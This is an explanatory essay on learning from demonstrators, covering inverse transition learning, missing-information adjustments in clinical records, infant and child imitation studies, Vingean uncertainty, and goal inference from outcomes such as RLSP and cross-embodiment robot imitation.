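Joint inference leaves open whether the demonstrator or the observer has the better world model. If the observer has good reason to think the demonstrator is competent, it can trust the demonstrator's model over its own and treat a surprising move as evidence about the world. For example, a driver who sees every local car leave the main road at the same junction may suspect that the road ahead is closed.

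### What one choice can reveal

Suppose one action always gives a reward of 5, and another gives 10 with probability p, which the observer doesn't know, and otherwise nothing. An expert who wants the highest average reward chooses the second. Its average reward is 10p, so p must be at least 0.5. On this view, an observer who had estimated p at 0.2, and so valued the second action at only 2, should raise its estimate of p rather than attribute the choice to carelessness or a love of risk.

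The observer should revise its estimate of p more when the expert is more reliable. If the observer began by treating every value of p as equally likely and the expert is perfectly rational, its average estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the expert is only Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the average rises to 0.72, and there is still a 14 per cent chance that p is below 0.5. The inference also requires that the expert could have taken the sure 5, because choosing the gamble reveals nothing about p if there was no alternative.

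The observer must also know the size of the prize. If the prize is an unknown r, the observer can infer only that p × r is at least 5. A prize of 10 with probability 0.5 would explain the choice, as would a prize of 100 with probability 0.05. Further choices of this kind don't separate p from r. If the expert later prefers a sure 7 to the gamble, then p × r lies between 5 and 7, but the prize could still be small and likely or large and unlikely. The observer therefore needs to know the expert's goal to correct its world model, whereas in IRL it needs a correct world model to infer the goal.

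Correcting the observer's world model in this way can also help it infer another person's goal. Suppose the expert chose the gamble over a sure 5, and the prize was known to be worth 10 to the expert. The probability of winning, p, is then at least 0.5. Now suppose a second competent person turns down the same gamble for a sure 5. If the prize is worth r to that person, p × r is at most 5, so r is at most 10. With its old estimate of 0.2 for p, the observer would have concluded only that r is at most 25.

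### Learning from what experts avoid

Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, extend this reasoning to sequences of decisions. They assume that the observer knows the reward function and that the expert is near-optimal, and infer the transition function from the expert's records. They argue that this suits medicine, where clinicians can say which outcomes are good but the body's response to a treatment is hard to predict.

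When experts avoid an action, that is evidence that the action was worse than the alternatives. The usual way to estimate transitions misses this evidence because it only counts how often each action led to each state. An avoided action has no counts, so the method can only assign every next state the same probability.

The method turns this evidence into constraints. In each recorded state, it treats the actions the expert took as acceptable and all others as unacceptable. The observer sets a tolerance, ε, and accepts a transition function only if the action values it implies meet two conditions:

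- any two acceptable actions differ in value by at most ε;
- every acceptable action is worth at least ε more than every unacceptable one.

In the gamble with a prize of 10, let ε be 1. If the expert always takes the gamble, then 10p − 5 is at least 1, so p is at least 0.6. If the expert sometimes takes the gamble and sometimes the sure 5, their expected values must be within 1 of each other, so p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Unlike the Boltzmann rule, these constraints don't rank the acceptable actions by how often the expert chose them. Benac and colleagues think this fits clinicians who regard several drugs as about equally good.

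In longer problems, an action's value depends on the transitions in every later state, which makes the constraints hard to solve directly. The algorithm for a single best estimate, called inverse transition learning, works in rounds:

1. Estimate the transitions by counting, and calculate the long-run value of each state.
2. Hold those values fixed and find the transition function closest to the counts that meets the constraints.
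3. Recalculate the values, add the constraints they imply, and repeat until the result meets both conditions in every recorded state.

The Bayesian version keeps a range of transition functions that meet the constraints, weighted by how well they fit the counts. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* (Benac, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2023) described an early version, which assumed that the observer already had the expert's full policy. That version drew transition functions at random and discarded those that broke a constraint. In the 2026 experiments nearly every random draw would have failed, so the newer algorithm moves gradually through the possible transition functions and bounces back when it hits a constraint. It rejects between 20 and 60 per cent of its samples.

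The researchers tested both versions on a 25-state grid and on ten randomly generated 15-state worlds. They compared both with simple counting and with Herman and colleagues' method, adapted to use the known reward. For each estimate, they computed the best policy and measured the percentage of states where it chose a truly acceptable action. They repeated the test with a new reward function that required actions the expert had avoided.

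| Test | Counting | Herman and colleagues | Single estimate | Bayesian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, original reward | 37 | 65 | 65 | 78 |
| Grid, new reward | 39 | 50 | 51 | 64 |
| Random worlds, original reward | 43 | 54 | 76 | 75 |
| Random worlds, new reward | 46 | 46 | 50 | 38 |

The expert's choices clearly helped with the original reward. They helped less with the new one, and in the random worlds the Bayesian version did worse than counting. The single estimate took under a second to compute, Herman and colleagues' method took about two minutes on the grid, and the Bayesian version took four hours.

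However, the learned transitions were not much more accurate. Their total distance from the true transition function fell from 141 with counting to 137 with the single estimate on the grid, and from 111 to 102 in the random worlds. The constraints imply that an avoided action is worse than the chosen one, but not where it leads, because an action can be bad in many ways. This matters little while the goal stays the same. In the random worlds, the new reward reversed the ranking of the states, so an observer then needed to know exactly where the avoided actions led.

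With the Bayesian version, the observer can at least detect this problem. If the transition functions it still allows lead to plans of very different value, the world model is too imprecise for the task. In the experiments, this disagreement correlated strongly with how well the resulting policies performed.

The researchers tested the methods on treatment for dangerously low blood pressure, using MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The single estimate led to a treatment that clinicians considered acceptable in every state, compared with 56 per cent of states for Herman and colleagues' method and 52 per cent for counting. With a second reward function, the figures were 97, 68 and 58 per cent. The perfect score is limited evidence for the method, because the constraints require the treatments clinicians gave to outrank those they didn't. Nobody knows the true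 transition function for these patients, so the test can't show whether the method learned anything correct about their bodies.

In one group of patients, clinicians never gave intravenous fluid. Herman and colleagues' method assigned all the probability to a single outcome of giving it, which seems implausible. Inverse transition learning assigned almost equal probability to each possible outcome. That is more sensible, but it also suggests that the clinicians' avoidance of fluid revealed little about what fluid would do.

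Benac and colleagues also inferred the reward together with the transitions on the grid, and the results were about as good as with the known reward. But their starting guess for the reward was already nearly correct. It gave 10 for reaching the goal and 0 everywhere else, and the true reward differed only in its penalties along the way. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an observer can learn an unknown goal this way.

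### When the records leave something out

The constraints can mislead an observer whose records omit something the expert saw. The doctors who choose between Treatments A and B use a blood pressure reading that the database lacks, so inverse transition learning would infer that the two treatments are about equally good for everyone, even though each is clearly better for some patients.

Conventional IRL with β = 1 would make B worth 1.1 more than A, to match the 75 per cent of patients who received B, and so treat every use of A as a mistake. In their work on missing observations, published in May 2026, Benac and colleagues instead assume that the doctors were near-optimal and calculate how much unrecorded information they would have needed. The method, minimum-perturbation IRL, gives each patient's record n its own adjustment, zₙ, which stands for everything relevant that the doctor knew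 and the database omits. It then solves

minimise Σ ‖zₙ‖ subject to Σ ‖aₙₜ − π(zₙ, xₙₜ)‖ ≤ ζ

Here xₙₜ is the recorded data on patient n at time t, aₙₜ is the treatment given, and π is the best policy once the adjustment is included. The bars denote size in the first sum and the mismatch between actual and predicted treatment in the second. The number ζ is the total mismatch the observer will accept.

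Suppose the observer wants the model to give each actual treatment a probability of at least 0.9. For a patient who received B, the model already gives B a probability of 0.75, so adding 1.1 to its reward is enough. For a patient who received A, the model gives A only 0.25, so its reward must rise by 3.3. The average adjustment is 0.25 × 3.3 + 0.75 × 1.1, or about 1.65 per patient. If the database had included blood pressure, the shared reward could have explained every treatment without any adjustment.

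The method adds z directly to the reward. If the model could scale z freely, a small z with a large multiplier would have the same effect as a large z, so the size of z would not be informative. Each component of z raises or lowers the reward for one action near one point in the space of recorded states, so the adjustments also show where information seems to be missing. The method counts an adjustment once per patient, however many decisions it affects.

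Training has two phases. In the first, every z is zero, and the algorithm fits one reward function to all the records, as ordinary IRL does. In the second, it freezes that reward and searches for the smallest adjustments that explain the remaining decisions. A penalty keeps the policy for z = 0 close to what it was after the first phase. Without the frozen reward and the penalty, the algorithm could improve the fit by changing the shared model, and the size of z would no longer measure what the records failed to explain.

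The researchers tested the method on simulated navigation, simulated brain-cancer treatment and the intensive-care records. In the navigation tasks, the expert turned left or right depending on a fact hidden from the observer. In the cancer simulation, the expert decided each month for 30 months whether to give chemotherapy. Accuracy below is the percentage of the expert's actions that each model matched. For navigation, it covers only the places where the expert had to choose.

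| Data | What the observer lacked or saw | Ordinary IRL | With adjustments | Average size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Lacked one fact, used for one turn | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation | Lacked one fact, used for two turns | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Lacked two facts, one for each turn | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Cancer | Saw all but one feature | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Saw time and two tissue measures | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
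| Cancer | Saw only time | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | Saw all recorded features | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Saw time and weak predictors | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Saw only time | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

Within each kind of data, the adjustment grew with the amount of relevant information the researchers hid. In navigation, it depended on the number of hidden facts, not the number of turns. In intensive care, adding variables that hardly predict treatment left the adjustment almost unchanged, while adding all the recorded variables cut it by nearly 60 per cent. The timing of the adjustments also matched the errors of ordinary IRL. When the observer of the cancer simulator saw only time, the largest adjustments were near the months when ordinary IRL did worst, around months 3, 9 and 22.

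The algorithm fits each patient's adjustment to the same decisions it then reproduces, so its accuracy of about 90 per cent in intensive care does not test prediction. The adjustments also cannot show what was missing. The adjustment of 5.63 that remains with all features recorded could reflect bedside observations that never reached the database, as Benac and colleagues suggest, but differences in doctors' habits would also produce adjustments. The researchers knew that the simulated demonstrators were experts because they had created them, but they assumed that the doctors in the hospital records were.

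### What people do

People watching someone more knowledgeable also choose between trusting the demonstrator and trusting their own understanding, and psychologists have studied this choice in infants as well as older people. In a 1988 experiment, Meltzoff showed 14-month-old infants an adult switching on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. A week later, about two thirds of the infants tried to do the same, although using a hand would have been easier.

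In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király repeated the experiment, but for some infants the adult first wrapped herself in a blanket and held it closed, so that her hands were busy. According to *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017), 69 per cent of the infants copied the head touch when her hands were free, but only 21 per cent did when they were busy. We would expect this difference from the gamble example, because an adult with free hands has turned down the easier method, perhaps because the head works better, while an adult with busy hands had no such choice, so her action reveals nothing about the lamp.

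Later experiments cast doubt on this explanation. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket distracted the infants. They first reproduced the original result: 71 per cent of infants copied the adult when her hands were free and 29 per cent when they were busy. They then had the adult wear the blanket during five minutes of play before the demonstration. Her hands were still busy during the demonstration, and the infants had had longer to notice this, but 73 per cent copied her. When red smiley faces were added to the table as a distraction, copying of an adult with free hands fell to 53 per cent, though with groups of about 15 infants this difference could easily be chance.

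Heimann and colleagues tested 63 children and found no significant difference between visible and covered hands. The adults in their study did not pretend to be cold, so it was less clear to the children why the hands were covered. Other researchers argue that infants copy the head touch when the adult's posture matches their own, because infants need their hands on the table to lean forward. Several laboratories have found the original pattern, but it is weak evidence that infants reason about what a demonstrator knows.

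Older children sometimes trust a demonstrator too much. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed a puzzle box to 12 young chimpanzees and to children aged three and four. A person removed a bolt from the top and pushed a stick into the hole, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. The steps at the top were useless because a barrier kept the stick away from the reward. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied the steps at both the top and the front. When the box was transparent and showed the barrier, the chimpanzees mostly skipped the useless steps, but the children kept copying them.

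Copying everything is a sensible policy for an observer with a poor world model when the box is opaque. But the children seemed to give the adult's actions more weight than what they could see inside a transparent box. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argue that watching the adult changes what children believe about how the object works. In their experiments, children often kept copying useless steps under time pressure and even after direct warnings. On this account, the children would be taking this section's view too far, by letting the expert's choices override good evidence about the world.

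Other findings suggest that children also copy for social reasons. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) tested 94 children aged five to eight with familiar objects that required little causal reasoning. Older children copied more useless actions, although they should understand the objects better. They also copied a live demonstrator more than one on video. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) found that children criticised a puppet for leaving out useless actions, but less often when the puppet acted in a different context from the demonstration. Their criticism looks more like enforcing the rules of a game than correcting a mistake about causes.

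Social pressure does not explain all copying, however. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo and had an actor posing as a visitor use it with unnecessary steps. Most of the children and adults who saw this copied every useless action, though nobody had taught them or told them they were in an experiment. In *Children's Imitation of Causal Action Sequences Is Influenced by Statistical and Pedagogical Evidence*, Buchsbaum and colleagues (2011) treated copying as an inference about which actions matter. They found that children's choices depended on which actions had preceded the effect and on whether the demonstrator was teaching.

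In these experiments, the learner has little choice about whether to watch. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, July 2026) reported four experiments in which people had to decide when watching was worthwhile. Players crossed a grid to reach a treasure chest, sometimes behind a barrier that only an amulet could open. One of several wizards had the amulet, and the player did not know which. Players lost 3 points for each step they took, 5 for asking a wizard, and 1 for watching another character take one step.

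Suppose there are two wizards, and visiting the wrong one wastes 17 points (four steps and a question). Guessing wastes 8.5 points on average, so watching an expert is worthwhile if the player can identify the right wizard within eight steps. But when there are several chests, the expert may be heading for one that needs no amulet, in which case the player learns nothing about the wizards from its route. The player therefore has to infer the expert's goal and knowledge together.

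Ying and colleagues built a model of an observer who does this with Bayes' rule and watches only when the expected saving exceeds the cost. They recruited 321 people and analysed the choices of 298. In each experiment, the model's predictions correlated with how long people watched at 0.90 or higher, although they had not fitted the model to human behaviour. Versions that left out either the other character's mind or the cost of watching did much worse. People watched somewhat more than the model predicted, perhaps from curiosity or caution.

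In the last experiment, players could watch an expert or a novice. The novice didn't know where the amulet was and tried the nearest wizard first. If there were few wizards and the novice was close to one, people preferred to watch the novice, because its next move would show whether that wizard had the amulet. If there were many wizards, they preferred the expert. So an observer can sometimes learn more about the world from a less knowledgeable demonstrator. The players had a large advantage over most observers, though, because the game labeled the expert.

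### Whether any behaviour can be made to look expert

The main objection to this view is that no choice could ever count as a mistake. In the gamble, the observer would conclude that p is at least 0.5 if the expert takes the risk and at most 0.5 if the expert refuses. Benac and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own method, where the adjustment for each patient could list every treatment the patient received. The fit would then be perfect even for a doctor who chose treatments by tossing a coin. Asking for the smallest adjustment would make such a doctor look extremely well informed rather than incompetent.

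Records of what happened after each action provide some protection. If the gamble pays out only 3 times in 20, a p of 0.5 or more is hard to believe, because such a gamble would pay out 3 times or fewer in less than one in 700 sets of 20 tries. The observer then has to conclude that the demonstrator chose poorly or that the observer itself misunderstood the prize. But this check works only for actions the demonstrator took, so it can't test the traveller's reasons for avoiding the bridge.

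The observer therefore needs to allow that it might be wrong about the demonstrator's competence. Suppose it sees a person take the gamble, though its own world model gives only a 10 per cent chance that p is at least 0.5. An expert takes the gamble only if p is that high, while someone with no skill takes it half the time.

| Chance of expertise before the choice | Chance that p is at least 0.5 afterwards | Chance of expertise afterwards |
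|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 17% |
| 90% | 68% | 64% |
| 99% | 96% | 95% |

A surprising choice makes the observer doubt both its world model and the person's skill, and its prior beliefs determine which it doubts more. If it started with even odds that the person was an expert, it should mostly conclude that the person is unskilled. It should rewrite its world model after a single choice only if it already had strong evidence of the person's skill.

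Agreement can partly replace that evidence. If three people, each with an even chance of being an expert, independently take the gamble, the probability that p is at least 0.5 rises to 75 per cent. But if two of them copied the first, the probability stays at 25 per cent. An observer at Edinburgh Zoo who arrived late and saw a series of visitors perform the same useless steps could easily mistake this for agreement among people who understood the box.

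Success is better evidence of skill, especially when the observer can judge results without understanding the moves, as with wins at chess. But it still leaves doubt about individual steps. The adult at the puzzle box got the reward every time, though half of her actions were useless. Inverse transition learning assumes that the expert's action was near-optimal in every recorded state, which overall success doesn't establish. A hospital's good survival rate would support trusting its doctors in general, but not the claim that each treatment they avoided was worse than the one they gave.

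A more direct test of the doctors' choices is to record blood pressure for a new group of patients. If treatments follow it closely, the doctors were responding to something real, and the observer could then use outcomes to check whether they responded well. The existing records might also help if they identify the doctor. If adjustments depend on who was on duty rather than on the patient, that would suggest habit instead of missing information.

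Correcting the world model helps little in chess, because a spectator who knows the rules already has an accurate one. A strong player's sacrifice suggests that the resulting position is better than it looks, so the spectator could raise their estimate of its value without finding the winning line. Inverse transition learning can't make this correction because, like joint inference, it doesn't deepen the observer's planning.

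Judging competence by results also requires knowing which results the demonstrator wanted. This is usually clear for doctors and chess players. When the goal is unknown, an apparent failure could be a success at something else, and the observer again knows only the product p × r. The observer would need to test the demonstrator on some tasks with known goals, which is also the setting in which Richens and colleagues proved that an agent's choices reveal its world model.

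## The view that goals should be read from outcomes when the plan is opaque

When an observer can't follow a demonstrator's plan, one option is to ignore the plan and infer the goal from the outcome the demonstrator brings about. For example, a chess spectator who can't follow a strong player's moves can still see who wins.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

The novelist Vernor Vinge once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, and his editor replied that nobody could write that story. An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named Vingean uncertainty after Vinge to describe the position of someone watching a more capable agent. As the agent's skill grows, the observer becomes less sure of its next action but more sure of the result.

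Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making them. Its programmers couldn't predict them all, but they knew it would steer the game towards a win. A comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that a person could run Deep Blue's whole calculation on paper. That is true, but it would take far too long to help a spectator. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived elsewhere and took a different route.

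Suppose a spectator gives a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The spectator makes the same predictions about each program's next move, but expects Deep Blue to do much better. Because the predictions are the same, that confidence must come from knowing what Deep Blue is trying to do and how good it is. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests that it has found something the spectator missed, while the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Standard IRL treats every demonstrator rather like RandomBlue, because it judges each move by the observer's own action values.

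### From a result to a goal

In these examples the observer knows the goal and predicts the result. Bayes' rule runs the inference the other way. For a goal G and an outcome o,

P(G | o) ∝ P(G) × P(o | a skilled agent wants G)

The last term adds up the probabilities of all the plans that end in o. The observer doesn't need to list those plans if it can estimate the total another way, such as from a record of past games.

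Suppose a strong player wins with probability 0.95 if it wants to win and 0.01 if it wants to lose. If the two goals start out equally likely, one win makes the odds 95 to 1 in favour of wanting to win, and two wins make them 9,025 to 1. A sacrifice along the way doesn't change the calculation, so it doesn't lead the spectator to think that the player wants to lose pieces.

The traveller at the closed bridge is a similar case. If the observer records only whether she reaches the town, it expects the same result from someone who loves river scenery and someone who doesn't. The probability that she has a taste for scenery therefore stays at 5 per cent, whereas watching her route had raised it to 72 per cent. But the observer avoids the mistake by ignoring her route, so it would never discover a real taste for scenery either.

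Now suppose the player might instead want to capture as many pieces as possible. Such a player would usually win too, since an opponent with few pieces left is easy to beat. If it wins with probability 0.90, a single win gives odds of only 0.95 / 0.90, or 1.06 to 1, that the player wants to win. It would take 85 wins in a row to reach 95 to 1. But a player who wants to win still fails to win one game out of 20, and each failure halves the odds, so the spectator would need about 270 games on average.

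Other starting positions separate the two goals much faster. The probabilities below are also invented, but they are based on real features of chess.

| Starting position | Wins if it wants to win | Wins if it wants captures | Odds after one win |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual one | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 to 1 |
| Several pieces are free to take, but taking them allows checkmate | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 to 1 |
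| King and rook against a lone king | 0.99 | 0.05 | 20 to 1 |

When the opponent has only a king left, a player who only wants captures has no reason to force checkmate, because a king can't be captured. One win from each of the last two positions gives combined odds of about 160 to 1. To choose these positions, the spectator must know enough chess to see that the two goals lead to different results, but doesn't need to know how to win from them.

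### Matching states and finding the goal state

Robots often learn from records that show states but not actions, such as videos. According to *Learning from Observation*, a learner with the same body and surroundings as the expert usually tries to reproduce each change from one state to the next. A learner with different dynamics instead matches the expert's state occupancy, or how often the expert visits each state, as Viano and colleagues' learner does.

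The reward often comes from a classifier that tells the expert's states from the learner's. With a perfect classifier, it is

r(s) = log(ρ_E(s) / ρ_L(s))

where ρ_E and ρ_L are the state occupancies of the expert and the learner. A state that the expert visits twice as often as the learner has a reward of log 2, or 0.69. Once the learner matches the expert, the ratio is 1 and the reward is 0 in every state. The method can therefore produce a good policy, but the reward it ends with contains no information about the goal. It also counts every place on the way. If the woman who wants her train passes the bakery, the learner will pass it too.

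A more direct method is to identify the state the demonstrator was trying to reach. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes a program that represents the relationships in each video frame as a graph and condenses the graph into a list of numbers. The learner's reward depends on how close its current list is to the list for the goal frame. Because the reward depends on scenes rather than movements, a machine built differently from the demonstrator can in principle earn the same reward by moving differently.

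*GRACE* (2025) uses a language model to find the goal state. The model reads the sequence of states and the agent's instruction, marks the goal states, and writes a reward function in Python. It can also report that the sequence contains no goal state, which is useful if the demonstrator stopped early. However, the prompt for the reward function specifies high values for expert states and low values for all others, so states on the way to the goal could also earn a reward.

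Other programs ignore the demonstrator's behaviour and score how complete a task looks. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) points out that such scores can assess a robot without requiring it to act like the demonstrator. This helps when the task is known, but somebody still has to decide what counts as complete when it isn't.

### What people leave behind

An observer can sometimes learn about a goal without seeing any of the behaviour. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, consider a household robot that enters a room where Alice has been walking around for some time and finds an intact vase in the middle. If Alice didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot can infer that she wants it intact.

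Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times. If she is careless, the vase survives each crossing with probability 0.5 and all ten with probability 1 in 1,024. If she is careful, it survives each crossing with probability 0.99 and all ten with probability 0.90. An intact vase is therefore more than 900 times as likely if she is careful. A vase in a corner she never passes would survive either way, so the robot can't infer from it whether she is careful.

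Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), calculates the probability of the state s₀ that the robot finds by adding up every past that could have led to it:

P(s₀ | R) = Σ P(s₋T, a₋T, …, s₋₁, a₋₁, s₀ | R)

Here T is the number of steps Alice has taken. The probability of each past depends on the transition function and on how likely a maximum causal entropy agent with reward R would be to choose the actions in that past. The algorithm adjusts the weights of features such as "number of broken vases" until the observed state is as probable as possible. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a later framework for reward learning, treats the observed state as one that people chose from all the states they could have left behind.

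Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid worlds where the robot's stated reward left out something Alice cared about. They compared it with a robot that followed the stated reward alone, one that avoided changing any feature of the room, and one that avoided making other states harder to reach.

| Task | Stated reward only | Avoid change | Keep states reachable | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
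| Reach a door without breaking a vase | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| The same, with a moving toy train | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Harvest apples, with no stated reward | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, as instructed | Succeeded | Partly | Partly | Succeeded |
| Keep the train supplied, without being told | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
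| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

The robot designed to avoid change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stops moving. In the apple task, RLSP inferred that the robot should pick more apples because the basket had started empty and now held two. In the distant vase task, RLSP was given Alice's starting point, and no sensible route from there passed the vase. It therefore inferred nothing about the vase, and the robot walked through it. Without her starting point, RLSP also accounted for pasts in which Alice had needed to avoid the vase, and the robot went around it.

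These worlds are tiny, and the researchers supplied both the true transition function and the list of features. A weaker observer faces a deeper difficulty. The figure of 0.95 for the chess player could come from a record of results, but RLSP calculates the corresponding probability by planning as Alice would. Although the observer no longer looks at the actions, it still needs the planner, and if it can't follow the demonstrator's plan, it can't calculate this probability accurately.

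*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated robots, where listing every possible past is impossible. One neural network predicts the action that led to a state, and another predicts the state before it, so the program can work backwards from the observed state. It then runs its current policy forwards from the start of that simulated past. It raises the reward for features that appear more often in the backward run than in the forward run, and lowers it for features that appear less often.

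The researchers trained a policy on the true reward and gave the program 1, 10 or 50 states from it. The table shows the results with 10 states. "Averaging" rewards states whose features resemble the average of the observed ones. GAIL, an established imitation method, also received the expert's actions.

| Task | True reward known | Simulating the past | Averaging | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
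| Cheetah runs forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
| Hopper, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |

Averaging does no planning, so its success suggests that an observer that plans poorly can sometimes still infer the goal. A running cheetah has a high speed in nearly every frame, so a snapshot that includes speeds nearly reveals the task. But averaging failed on the pendulum and on several of the earlier grid worlds. It also failed to reproduce a cheetah balancing on one front leg, which the full method learned fairly well from a single state. A single snapshot of a jumping cheetah was much less informative, and the full method needed 50 states to match the jump closely.

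### Demonstrators with different bodies

People can often tell what someone is trying to do even when they would have to do it differently themselves. In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots can do this after watching a video of a human. In one example, the human makes tea with a tea bag. The robot may find the same objects in the same places, the tea bag somewhere else, loose tea leaves instead of a bag, or only matcha powder, which it would have to mix in rather than steep.

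The team evaluated nine models in simulation and four of them on real two-armed robots. The models were trained first on human and robot recordings of other tasks, then on ten robot demonstrations of each new task. Human judges watched the real robots and decided whether they had succeeded.

| What changed in the robot's scene | Average of four models | Best model at the first three levels |
|---|---|---|
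| Nothing | 42% | 53% |
| The positions of the objects | 42% | 57% |
| The objects, but not their kind | 39% | 56% |
| The kind of object, so the robot had to use it differently | 29% | 29% |

Without practice on the new tasks, the best success rates were 13 per cent in simulation and 29 per cent on real robots. Zhou and colleagues conclude that current models struggle to carry out the same intent with a different kind of object. But the test doesn't show whether the models failed to infer the intent or failed to act on it. A robot could correctly infer that it should make a drink and still fail to mix the powder. The researchers had also adapted the models from other uses, so methods designed to infer goals might do better.

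The robot can't perform some human movements even with identical objects. Takebayashi and colleagues estimate which ones by training a network to compress and reconstruct the robot's own movements. The network is worse at reconstructing unfamiliar movements, so a large error suggests that the robot can't reproduce what it is watching. They give each step of a demonstration a weight between 0 and 1 that falls as the error grows.

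In a simple test, a moving dot with a speed limit was given ten demonstrations it could follow and ten along almost the same path that were too fast. After 100 rounds of training, the average weights were 0.14 for the slow demonstrations and 0.02 for the fast ones. After 3,000 rounds, they were 0.92 and 0.14. The dot reached its target in 90 per cent of trials, compared with 15 per cent without the weights. A four-legged robot then learned from 30 human recordings to pick up an object. The recordings deliberately included movements that were too fast or too steeply tilted. The robot succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of simulated trials and 70 to 80 per cent of real ones, compared with 35 to 42 per cent and 10 to 20 per cent without the weights. The method assesses only the robot's movements, so it can't yet detect when an obstacle or rough ground makes a step impossible.

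The demonstrator can also adapt to the observer. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026) asked 15 people to demonstrate tasks with a hand-held gripper. A model of the robot's dynamics predicted how well the robot could follow each movement. Some participants saw this prediction on a screen afterwards, some felt the handle vibrate when they exceeded the robot's limits, and some received both kinds of feedback. With both, the trained robots inserted a peg in 90 per cent of trials and traced circles in 88 per cent. With no feedback and no filtering of difficult movements, the rates were 0 and 27 per cent.

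Most of that improvement seems to come from better demonstrations. When Takahashi and colleagues switched off the filtering but kept the demonstrations made with feedback, success was still 88 per cent on both tasks. With only the first half of those demonstrations, filtering raised success much more, from 32 to 76 per cent for the peg and from 36 to 64 per cent for the circles. Everyone demonstrated without feedback first, so practice probably explains part of the difference.

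An observer inferring a goal shouldn't entirely discard movements that are too difficult for it to copy. If someone jumps a fence to fetch a ball, a robot that can't jump should still treat holding the ball as the goal, and look for a gate instead of copying the leap.

### When outcomes mislead

A skilled agent causes many things it doesn't want. In the vase room, RLSP gave carpets a small positive reward because most routes to Alice's door crossed them. It also gave a small reward for carrying apples, and in the battery task it inferred that Alice disliked having batteries, although she had only used one to run the train. None of these errors spoiled the robot's behaviour, but each could matter in another setting. For example, a robot acting on the battery inference might throw away spare batteries. Considering a range of starting points removed the reward for carpets because some of the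 imagined routes avoided them. This works for the same reason as varying the chess positions.

By-products are especially hard to recognise when several people share a space. Lindner and colleagues note that the state of a room then reflects everyone's actions and the limits they place on each other, whereas the algorithm assumes a single person. For example, if a kitchen radio is always on low, the low volume may be a compromise that nobody likes.

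An agent may want other outcomes only as a step towards something else. Arbital gives the example of a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry energy efficiently without knowing what the energy is for. Energy helps with almost any goal, so P(o | G) is high for nearly all goals and the observation hardly favours one over another. Observers may therefore be more certain of a capable agent's methods than of its aims.

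Rewarding intermediate states can also produce the wrong behaviour. Lindner and colleagues rewarded the simulated cheetah for being close to any one of the observed states. It scored −10 at running forwards with 10 states and −126 with 50, although averaging the same states gave scores in the thousands. The cheetah could probably earn the reward by holding one pose from mid-stride.

In a task with several stages, the goal must include memory of earlier stages. For example, arriving at a customer's door completes a delivery only if the courier has already collected the parcel. A reward machine represents such a goal as a set of stages with rules for moving between them. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) works out what data an observer needs to infer a reward machine from states and the demonstrator's policy, without seeing any rewards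 or labels for the stages. In the paper's method, the observer also requests extensions of the most useful demonstrations. Because the method uses the policy, it relies on more than outcomes. So far it has been shown in grid worlds.

Luck is a problem when the observer sees few outcomes. Someone who takes a 50/50 gamble between A and B and gets A has not chosen A over B. RLSP corrects for this by lowering the credit it gives to the state that happened and raising the credit for those that could have happened, in proportion to their probabilities. The correction requires the right transition function. Lindner and colleagues drop it because it takes a lot of computation and averages out to zero. It is exactly zero in a deterministic world, but when outcomes depend on chance, it cannot average out over a single observed state.

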